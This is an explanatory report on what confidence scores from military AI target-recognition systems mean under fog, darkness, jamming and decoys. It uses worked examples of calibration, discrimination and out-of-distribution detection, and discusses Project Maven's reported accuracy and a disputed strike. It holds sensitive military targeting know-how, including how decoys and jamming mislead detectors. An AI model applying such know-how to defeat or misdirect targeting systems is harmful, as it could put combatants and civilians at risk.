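# Communicating Uncertainty from Military AI Systems under Degraded and Contested Conditions

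## What does a military AI system's confidence score mean?

Military AI systems find objects in images and radar returns and sort them by type. Newer systems also recommend what to do about those objects. These systems often attach a confidence score to each output, as a percentage or a value between 0 and 1. People tend to read this score as the probability that the output is correct. Whether that reading is safe depends on the data the developers checked the score against and on how closely current conditions resemble that data.

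Most published measurements of confidence come from research on driving, satellite images and civilian drones, and few come from military systems. Most of the imagery that armies collect for target acquisition is secret, as Ratches explained in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011). The published measurements may not hold for military systems, although the same definitions of confidence apply.

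### From the sensor to the operator

In aided target recognition, software marks possible targets in an image, and a person judges whether the marks are right and what to do about them. In automatic target recognition, no person steps in, as in the last seconds of a missile's flight. For example, a small drone using aided recognition might carry a thermal camera along a tree line at dusk, where a vehicle stands under the trees. The software first removes noise from the image and steadies the frame. It then picks out regions that might contain an object and measures their features, such as shape and heat. A classifier compares those features with what it learned from labelled training images and computes a score.

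A threshold then determines whether the software shows the soldier a detection. Ratches writes that developers choose the threshold by weighing the share of real targets they want to catch against the rate of false alarms they will accept. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer vehicles but draws more boxes around rocks and bushes. In ground combat, these false alarms can become so frequent that the operator switches the software off.

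The drone then transmits the detection. Lafontaine's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes a US Army experiment in which drones searched an area by themselves and sent what they found to a shared map on equipment that soldiers already carry. The Army had not yet fielded the system as of August 2025.

Decision-support systems sit further up the chain. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as software that uses various AI tools to "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Both can make the same mistake about the same truck, but a nomination makes it easier for the user to let the system decide whom to strike.

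The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes it as the software platform of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that dates from 2017, with Palantir as the main integrator. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite images or drone video, and each appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. In one interface, the user can confirm the label, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

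*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in October the Marine Corps announced access for all its commands, including the reserves. CSIS describes the yellow box but doesn't mention a number beside it, so the percentages below do not come from any particular product.

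By the end of this chain, a score can appear to support more claims than it does. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) imagines an output that gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and then recommends long-range artillery. This output contains at least four claims: the object is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, it poses a threat, and artillery is the best response. An image classifier's score bears on whether the object is a tank, but the output doesn't show which of the claims the 85% covers.

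People along the chain need different information about how reliable the output is. The analyst who confirms or rejects a yellow box has to judge that one box. The officer who approves the strike has to know how much the recommendation depends on that box. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use such a system, and for that decision average reliability under the expected conditions matters more than any single score. The study also recommends that units share performance figures with testers and data scientists, who can compare scores with outcomes. The ICRC stresses that the legal duties stay with the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, so a high confidence score does not relieve them of those duties.

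### Four questions behind one number

A single percentage can answer any of four questions: is something there, what is it, where is it, and is the information current?

Radar specialists treat detecting an object and classifying it as separate tasks. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey, describes a detection stage, which finds candidate regions in a large scene, and a classification stage, which names what is in them. Ratches divides classification into finer levels, from tracked or wheeled, to truck or tank, to M1 or T-72, and finally to the particular car that brought a roadside bomb. Performance drops steeply as the distinctions become finer. Suppose a system is 95% sure that a vehicle is present and, if one is, 60% sure that it is a tank. The chance of a tank is then 57%. A designer could justify displaying any of these three figures as the confidence score.

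Testers also have to decide how closely a predicted box must match an object's true location to count as correct. The common rule divides the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together, and counts the detection as correct if the ratio passes some limit, often 0.5. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels sits 5 pixels to one side, the ratio is 0.90. For a box of 10 by 10 pixels, the same offset gives 0.33, and the detection counts as wrong. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examines this problem in infrared drone images where a person fills on average 0.09% of the frame. Boxes that visibly sit on the person fail the overlap rule, and training against that rule lowers the detector's confidence where it should be high. So "correct 80% of the time" has no fixed meaning until the tester states what counts as correct. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional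 object detection, calibrates and measures confidence in an object's class separately from confidence in its position, in snow as well as in normal conditions.

An image classifier's confidence score describes what is in the picture, not whether the information is current. If the classifier gives a sharp photograph of a truck a score of 99%, it will give the same photograph the same score six hours later, when the truck may be in another town.

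### Noise and ignorance

A confidence score can be low or misleading for two reasons. The first is noisy data, which causes what the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. At long range in rain, for example, a tank and a truck can produce nearly the same thermal image, and more training on such images will not help the model tell them apart. The second is a gap in the model's training, which causes epistemic uncertainty. The image may be clear but show something unlike anything in the training data. A closer look or a better sensor helps with noise, whereas a training gap calls for new training data or a person who recognises the object.

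The way many classifiers compute confidence hides the difference. For each type it knows, the network produces a raw score *z*, and a formula known as softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of type *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all known types)

Suppose a network is trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and cars, and produces raw scores of 3.2, 1 and 0 for an image. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, giving "tank" about 87% and splitting the rest between the other two. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of satellite images under cloud, uses the largest probability as the confidence, which is common practice. But the three probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". If a combine harvester, absent from the training images, produces the same raw scores, the screen will also show a tank at 87%.

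CSET makes a similar distinction for commanders between irreducible uncertainty, such as what the enemy will do next, and context shifts, in which a system operates in a setting meaningfully different from its training data. The two distinctions match only loosely, since uncertainty about an enemy's intentions differs from uncertainty caused by blurred pixels, but the practical advice is close. Some doubt will remain however good the system is, and some arises because people are using it in the wrong setting.

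### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the system is correct, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across changing conditions, reports that a detector can give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and that this miscalibration can vary with the type and size of the object.

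Expected calibration error condenses the disagreement into one figure. The tester sorts outputs into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups *b* of (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in the group and *N* is the total number of outputs. Zero means perfect agreement. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the result does not show whether the system's confidence scores were too high or too low.

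In an invented example, a system marks 1,000 detections as 87% certain in clear weather, and 870 of them are correct, so the calibration error is zero. In fog, it marks another 1,000 detections as 87% certain, but only 600 are correct. The calibration error is now 0.27, and the number of wrong detections has risen from 130 to 400. The display still shows 87%, so the operator cannot tell from the screen that the real figure is 60%. *Military AI*, an opinion article by Oktenli, uses the same 87% and argues that the figure "means almost nothing" outside the conditions in which developers validated a system. That is a little too strong for this example, where the system is still right more often than wrong.

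Fog is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Much smaller changes can also cause it. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which works with a standard set of 3,671 military radar images, lists viewing angle, background and clutter in the scene among the things that distort confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states that a classifier is calibrated with respect to data drawn from a given distribution, so a claim that a system is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the data.

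Pooled test results can hide the problem. If testers combine 9,000 of the clear-weather detections with 1,000 from the fog, 8,430 of the 10,000 are correct. The calibration error for the whole test is 0.027, which looks excellent, but it is still 0.27 for a unit fighting in fog.

Detectors differ a good deal in how closely their confidence scores match their accuracy. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a comparison of detectors for self-driving cars, found one whose calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, so its scores were a poor guide to its accuracy even in clear weather. Detectors in the YOLO family, which process an image in a single pass, had low calibration error in every weather condition tested.

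Developers usually repair calibration after training by comparing scores with outcomes on a separate set of labelled examples and fitting a correction. A correction fitted in clear weather would leave the 87% unchanged, since it was accurate there, and the system would still show 87% in fog. In the invented example, a correction suited to fog would make the system correctly show 60% on every detection, but 400 of the 1,000 detections would still be wrong. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work on foggy street scenes that recalibration can repair confidence while accuracy still falls.

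### Discrimination

It also leaves the operator unable to tell which 400 detections are wrong. The score had the same weakness in clear weather, even though its calibration error was zero. All 1,000 detections carried the same 87%, so the operator could not use the score to find the 130 mistakes. A score's ability to separate correct outputs from wrong ones is called discrimination, and good calibration does not guarantee it.

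A second invented system is also right 870 times in 1,000. It marks 600 detections at 99%, of which 594 are correct, and 400 at 69%, of which 276 are correct. Like the first system, it has an average confidence of 87% and a calibration error of zero. But an analyst who has time to check only the 400 detections marked 69% will see 124 of the 130 mistakes. With the first system's uniform score, the analyst would find about 52 in 400 checks.

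The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The uniform 87% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the second system has about 0.82. Researchers use the same measure for any score meant to separate two groups, and *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) applied it to a network that forecasts safety from camera images. The network's AUROC fell from 0.944 under familiar conditions to 0.676 in the dark, 0.774 with blur and 0.756 when the images arrived late. Standard recalibration reduced the calibration error but worked less well once conditions had shifted.

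Discrimination is probably more useful to an analyst working through a queue of detections, because she can use the scores to decide where to spend her time. A commander deciding whether to use the system tonight needs scores that are calibrated for tonight's weather.

### Degraded and contested conditions

*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report partly funded by several technology companies, advises US forces to assume that their systems will operate in "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited" conditions. That phrase covers both accident and attack, which are useful to distinguish when interpreting confidence scores. Degraded conditions, such as fog, snow, a failing sensor or a lost link, reduce the quality or supply of data without hostile intent. In contested conditions, an adversary interferes with sensing, navigation or communication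 by jamming or deception. The two can look identical to an operator, who cannot tell from a dead video feed alone why it failed.

A calibrated confidence score of 87% means that about 13 in 100 outputs with that score will be wrong, provided that future conditions resemble those in which the system was tested. Fog makes a detector worse, but a tester can count the errors in a set of foggy images and expect roughly the same rate in the next fog of the same density. Adversaries make past error rates a less reliable guide because they have every reason to change the conditions. Tweedell (2022), in *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Research Laboratory, warned that aided target recognition can break when adversaries change their appearance or tactics. The ICRC goes further and holds that militaries must always expect such interference in conflict,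 and that deceptive behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete.

Decoys can have this effect, as another set of invented numbers shows. A system marks 100 objects as tanks at 87% confidence, and 87 of them are tanks. The enemy then sets out 200 inflatable tanks realistic enough to get the same score. The system now marks 300 objects as tanks at 87%, but only 87 of them, or 29%, are tanks. Accuracy fell because the enemy changed what is in the field, even though the software is the same and the images may be perfectly sharp. The enemy also chose where to put the decoys, so the errors occur where they help its side most.

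A second look also loses much of its value against a decoy, because a decoy built to fool a thermal camera will usually fool it again on the next pass. If errors were random and independent, two looks that each had a 13% chance of error would both be wrong in fewer than 2 cases in 100. An operator who sees 87% twice may believe that the system has confirmed its finding, even though the same decoy can cause both errors.

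## What do bad weather, jamming and deception do to the confidence score?

A decoy can leave the confidence score high because nothing is wrong with the image. Fog degrades the image, and a broken video link leaves the system with no image. Software can usually detect a broken link, but fog is harder to detect, and a good decoy may produce no signs the software can detect.

### Missing, corrupted and false data

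Data goes missing when a link drops, a sensor breaks, cloud blocks a satellite's view of the ground, or jamming drowns out a radio signal. Software can detect most of these gaps by checking whether expected data has arrived. If a camera should deliver 30 frames a second and nothing has arrived for two seconds, the program can replace the confidence score with a warning. But some designs hide the gap. A display may hold the last good frame, and a tracker may keep predicting a vehicle's position after it stops detecting the vehicle, so the operator sees a box that no current image supports. A language model can also produce a fluent assessment when part of the intelligence is missing.

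A detector can also miss an object even when the image arrives normally. Detectors attach scores only to the boxes they draw, so if fog hides a tank completely, the screen shows an empty field, with no low score to suggest that anything went wrong.

Corrupted data arrives on time and in the right format but describes the scene badly. Rain blurs edges, darkness removes contrast, and weak jamming adds noise to a radar return. The detector processes the damaged input as it would clean input and computes a score from whatever features remain. Accuracy usually drops, but confidence may drop, stay the same or rise, because nothing in the calculation ensures that confidence changes with accuracy.

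Deception produces data that looks normal but is wrong. An inflatable tank can produce a sharp image, and deceptive jamming can put an echo on a radar screen where no aircraft is flying. False navigation signals can make a drone miscalculate its own position, so that it reports a real tank at the wrong coordinates. The classifier's 87% confidence that the object is a tank may still be reasonable, but it doesn't measure whether the reported location is right. Image quality checks won't catch any of these errors, because the deception doesn't degrade the image.

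The same adversary can cause all three problems in one evening. An operator who sees the video cut out and then return may assume the interference has stopped when it has only become less obvious.

### Why an unfamiliar object can get a high score

Softmax uses only the differences between a network's raw scores. If we subtract 10 from each of the earlier scores for tank, truck and car (3.2, 1 and 0), they become −6.8, −9 and −10, and "tank" still gets 87%. So an object that matches all three types poorly can still appear on the screen as a confident detection if it matches "tank" slightly better than the others.

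The size of the differences between raw scores also affects the probability. In a typical network, each raw score is a weighted sum of features measured in the image, such as heat or the length of an edge. If an unfamiliar machine has the same features as a tank, only stronger, the raw scores might double to 6.4, 2 and 0. The probability of "tank" would then rise to 99%, although no training image looked like this machine. If fog weakens the features and halves the original scores, the probability falls to 65%. A disturbance can therefore raise or lower confidence depending on which features it changes, and the operator can't see which ones have changed.

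Training does little to prevent the problem. For each labelled image, the training program adjusts the network to raise the correct type's score relative to the others. This produces boundaries between the known types, and confidence tends to grow with distance from a boundary. A combine harvester may land far on the tank side and get a high tank score, even though the training images included no examples in that region. Developers can add an "other" category, but they have to fill it with examples, and a new object may resemble none of them.

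Many detectors compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each type, and these probabilities need not add up to 100%. This is an improvement because an unfamiliar object can get a low score for every type. But the usual formula turns a raw score of 3.2 into 96%, so an unfamiliar object with enough tank-like features still gets a high score as a tank.

### Five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

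The most detailed recent figures on corrupted images come from driving research. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (November 2026) trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam video. It then tested them, with no further training, on 3,563 other clear images and on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another collection, ACDC. A box counted as correct if it had the right label and an overlap ratio above 0.5.

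Three of the detectors belong to the single-pass YOLO family. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while DETR uses a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The table shows each detector's calibration error and the share of its clear-weather accuracy that it lost at night. Accuracy here means mean average precision, a standard measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

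| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Accuracy lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

DETR had the largest errors, and the study's precision and recall figures imply that about 40% of its boxes were correct by day and about 20% at night. If its scores were too high throughout, and if the calibration test counted the same boxes, its average confidence fell only from about 83% to 77% while its accuracy halved. This rough reconstruction fits the usual worry about corrupted data, which is that errors multiply while confidence scores barely change.

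The YOLO models also lost more than half their accuracy at night, yet their calibration error fell slightly. The study doesn't explain why. Darkness may have lowered their confidence scores about as much as their accuracy, which is what a user would want.

The way testers compute the error may also explain the result. Detectors can draw many faint boxes, which have scores near zero and are nearly all wrong. Suppose a detector draws 9,500 boxes at 1% confidence, of which 1% are right, and 500 boxes at 80% confidence, of which half are right. The calibration error is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015, which is in the range of the YOLO models. But for an operator who sees only the 500 strong boxes, confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points. The study doesn't report whether it discarded faint boxes before counting, so this explanation remains possible.

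Calibration error also leaves out every object the detector doesn't draw a box around. At night, YOLOv8n found only about 5 of the 57 buses in the test images, compared with about half in clear weather. The buses it missed had no effect on its calibration error of 0.014, so a commander who took that figure to mean the detector was reliable at night would be wrong.

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather accuracy, about 80% averaged over the four conditions, but its calibration error was more than ten times that of the YOLO models. So a detector can keep most of its accuracy in bad weather and still give misleading confidence scores.

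I would be careful about blaming the weather for all of this.

The two image collections also differ in their cameras and roads, and the study did not test the detectors on ACDC images taken in clear weather. In fog, no detector lost more than 3% of its accuracy, yet DETR's calibration error rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Some of that rise may come from the change of collection. DETR was also much less accurate than the other detectors in clear weather (0.28 against 0.56 to 0.68), so its results may not apply to better-trained transformers.

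None of these tests used a thermal camera or a military vehicle, but they show that a calibration figure for one detector doesn't carry over to another, even on the same images. They also give developers a reason to consider setting separate thresholds for each weather condition.

### Radar under jamming

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and in nearly all weather. But a vehicle's image changes a lot with the viewing angle and with small changes to the vehicle. Radar researchers therefore separate standard operating conditions, where test images closely resemble the training images, from extended operating conditions, where the two differ in some important way.

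The distinction is closely tied to MSTAR, an American military research programme of the 1990s. The usual standard test trains a system on MSTAR images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and tests it on images taken at 15 degrees. An extended test might use 30 degrees, or a different variant of the same tank. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* gives a longer list of what a robust system must cope with, including moving parts, partial concealment and electronic jamming. It judges systems on accuracy, generalization, robustness and efficiency, but not on calibrated confidence.

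The same gap appears in *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a jamming study by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology. It uses range profiles, which record how strongly the parts of an aircraft reflect along the radar's line of sight. An aircraft shows up as a pattern of peaks. Some jamming buries those peaks in noise, and some adds false peaks, which the network may mistake for parts of the aircraft. The study combined up to four types of jamming in a single profile.

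The network separates each profile into a part dominated by the aircraft and a part dominated by the jamming, then classifies both. On twelve simulated aircraft types, it identified the aircraft correctly about 94% of the time on average, against 86% for the best competing network. In the harshest test, where noise and jamming each carried ten times the energy of the aircraft's echo, its accuracy on aircraft fell to about 76%, but it still identified the full combination of jamming types in about 92% of cases.

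Zhao and colleagues added all the jamming by computer, even to the profiles measured from real aircraft. They also trained and tested the network on the same four types of jamming, so the 76% applies only to types it had seen in training.

In a separate test, the researchers treated three of the twelve aircraft types as unknown. The AUROC for telling unknown from known aircraft was about 0.91, so in roughly one in ten pairs of a known and an unknown aircraft, the system scored the known one as more likely to be unknown.

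The study reports accuracy and the rejection of unknown aircraft, but not calibration. Its network gives each aircraft type a probability, but the researchers didn't compare those probabilities with outcomes. At the harshest setting, about 24% of the answers were wrong, and we don't know whether the network gave those answers probabilities of 40% or 99%.

### When real targets are rare

Testers can't say what share of a detector's alerts are right without knowing how common real targets are, even if they know exactly how much the detector has degraded. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. In good conditions, it detects 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other objects. That gives 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so 67% of the alerts are right. In bad conditions, it detects 60% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 15% of the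 other objects. That gives 60 correct alerts and 135 false ones, so only 31% of the alerts are right.

| Real targets per 1,000 objects | Targets detected | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 135 | 67% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 105 | 57% |
| 100 | 90% | 15% | 225 | 40% |
| 100 | 60% | 15% | 195 | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | about 59 | 15% |

In this example, the false alarms do more damage than the missed targets because non-targets outnumber targets nine to one. As the detector gets worse, the number of alerts on the screen rises from 135 to 195, while the number of real targets found falls from 90 to 60.

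The last row involves no bad weather or jamming at all. The detector is as good as in the first row, but the enemy has moved most of its vehicles elsewhere, and 85% of the alerts are now false. A short formula shows why:

odds that an alert is right = (real targets ÷ other objects) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In good conditions the second ratio is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. If testers used equal numbers of targets and other objects, the odds that an alert is right would be 18 to 1, and a score of 95% on each alert would be calibrated. Where one object in ten is a target, the odds fall to 2 to 1, but the screen may still show 95% for alerts that are right 67% of the time.

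GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts the Maven Smart System's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If those 5,000 were raw alerts, the error rates in the example would make about 1,670 of them wrong in good conditions and about 3,460 in bad ones. The real number could be much lower, since people may have already checked many of these targets.

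### What is publicly known about Maven's accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven come from Manson's February 2024 story for Bloomberg. Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The software's accuracy fell in snow, and its training data was heavily weighted towards deserts. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the story's account of a 2020 live-fire exercise in which soldiers destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified, a first for the Army.

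These percentages describe image recognition, not the whole Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with many other sources. They also can't be used on their own in the formula above, because we can't calculate the share of correct alerts from a 60% success rate without also knowing the false-alarm rate.

This 60% figure is easy to confuse with an older one. *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, December 2017) reported on a trial with video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. The trade site UAS Vision quotes General Shanahan, who oversaw the project, as explaining that the software was "flying against a different environment than it was trained on". His team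 revised the algorithm six times in about eight days.

Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, describes the early deployments less favorably. According to Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped at times, and during one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 80% from 2017, since the share of alerts that are wrong and the share of objects identified correctly are different measures. A detector whose alerts are mostly wrong can also be useful if someone has time to check each one.

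The interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the first weeks of the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the American software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The military gathered more satellite images, pressed its contractors for better algorithms overnight, and trained them on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find vehicles. So retraining can repair some of the damage from distribution shift, at least when the new conditions last long enough to supply examples. Manson also says that automatic target recognition on board drones has not succeeded so far, although Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer.

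The 2024 figures seem to be the latest public accuracy rates. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that its algorithms assisted is still classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*), so it is hard to test whether accuracy improved.

One case in Shabibi's investigation shows how little an accuracy rate may measure. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said all three were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. A test that measured only whether the software had found a vehicle would have counted this detection as correct.

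## How can a system tell that its own output has become unreliable?

After an exercise, testers can count a system's errors by comparing its outputs with what was there. During an operation, the correct answers aren't yet known, so the system has to estimate its own reliability from indirect evidence, such as past errors, disagreement between models or the state of the sensor. Each method relies on an assumption about current conditions that bad weather or an enemy can make false.

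### Rescaling the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found was often the most effective of the methods it compared. The developer divides every raw score by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

probability of type *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all known types)

The developer fits *T* on labelled images held back from training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With the earlier raw scores of 3.2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2.4 lowers "tank" from 87% to 60%, the right figure for the foggy images in the earlier example. "Tank" scores highest at any temperature, so rescaling never changes the system's answer.

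The method assumes that the held-back images resemble the ones the system will process. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this assumption on satellite-image models by fitting the temperature on clean images and then adding cloud. At the third level of cloud, models pretrained on satellite data had an average calibration error of 0.400 without rescaling and 0.403 with it. For general-purpose models, the error rose from 0.241 to 0.251 with rescaling.

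Rescaling can also make calibration worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted after training worked well when images were mildly damaged, but when the damage was severe they could leave calibration worse than if no correction had been applied. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), temperature scaling often worsened a transformer's calibration, including in snow. More elaborate versions do better, but in *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) the error of every method tested, including the study's own, rose steadily as the damage got worse.

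### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, run them all on each image and average their probabilities. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025), for example, used groups of four. The networks should agree when the training data determines the answer, but they may differ on an unfamiliar object because training did not force them to treat it the same way.

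A common measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is 0 when a network is certain and 1 when it splits its probability evenly between two types:

disagreement = entropy of the average probabilities − average of the networks' entropies

Suppose four networks each have to decide between a tank and a truck. The table gives the probability of "tank" from each network.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Average | Disagreement |
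|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank blurred by rain | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Unfamiliar machine | 98% | 96% | 44% | 2% | 60% | 0.59 |

Both rows have the same average, but the disagreement between the networks distinguishes noisy data from a gap in training. Running four networks takes about four times the computing power of running one, which a small drone may not have.

Some variants need less computation. A Bayesian neural network stores a range of values for each weight, so one network can produce many slightly different answers. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) used the spread of those answers to flag radar images that an attacker had manipulated. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) instead compares a network's answer on a lightly altered copy of an image with its answers on several heavily altered copies, and treats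 a large average difference as uncertainty.

Agreement between networks is useful evidence of reliability only if the networks tend to make different mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles repaired only part of the damage that cloud did to calibration, possibly because networks trained on the same images can learn to rely on the same misleading cues. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on MSTAR radar images with the vehicle blacked out. They still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing, by using the ground around it. On a newer collection, Shaya trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 23% with whole images and 31% with the background removed, so the background had been misleading the networks. The pattern held across three training runs with different random starts.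 Shaya didn't measure whether the three networks made the same errors, but if they did, their agreement would have made wrong answers seem reliable.

### Models that output an amount of evidence

An evidential model tries to get the same information from a single network. For each known type, it outputs an amount of evidence *e*, which can't be negative. With *K* known types, the usual formulas are:

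probability of type *i* = (*e*ᵢ + 1) / (total evidence + *K*)

ignorance = *K* / (total evidence + *K*)

| Image | Evidence for tank, truck, car | Probability of "tank" | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a tank | 37, 2, 0 | 90% | 7% |
| Tank or truck in heavy rain | 20, 19, 0 | 50% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar machine | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 75% |

In the rain, the network has plenty of evidence, but it points both ways. For the unfamiliar machine, it has almost none.

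*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could help in a military coalition, where analysts may have to use a partner's software they have never tried. In its scenario, the enemy adopts a new camouflage pattern, the model reports high ignorance, and the analyst learns not to rely on its label. The paper calls the scenario "somewhat contrived" and does not test it.

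The weak point is that the network predicts the amount of evidence based on what it learned from its training data. If an unfamiliar machine has strong tank-like features, the network can produce a lot of evidence for "tank". Developers therefore penalize unjustified evidence during training, but *Invascal* (2026), a study of laser scans of roads, found that a common penalty can make the reported uncertainty less accurate.

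Another remedy is to train the network on artificial examples of unfamiliar objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) did so for road scenes and reached an average false-positive rate of 2.5% across five benchmarks. The method's performance on a battlefield would probably depend on how closely the artificial examples resemble what the enemy uses.

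### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate check can measure how far a new image lies from the training images, without relying on the classifier's own confidence score. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it assigns a label, and similar images should get similar lists. The check finds the distance from the new image's list to the nearest list from the training data, and flags the image as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a limit. The developer might set the limit so that only 1% of familiar images get flagged.

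This assumes that unfamiliar images are the ones the classifier gets wrong. US Navy and Air Force researchers tested that assumption on radar images of ten vehicle types in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025). They trained 50 networks on simulated images with heavy noise added and examined four closely. The table shows two of those four.

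| Test images | Network A: flagged | Network A: correct | Network D: flagged | Network D: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | 66% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Real, at about the training angle | 30% | 69% | 32% | 87% |
| Real, at 30 degrees (114 images of two types) | 88% | 26% | 96% | 81% |

Both networks were more accurate on the noise-free simulated images than on the real ones, yet the check flagged far more of the simulated images. At 30 degrees, it flagged slightly more images for network D than for the other network, even though D was about three times as accurate. A unit that switched off a network whenever the number of flags rose would often have switched off one that was working well.

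The flags did carry some information about individual images. On real images near the training angle, network A was right on 76% of the unflagged images and 52% of the flagged ones. Rainey and colleagues still conclude that the check is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

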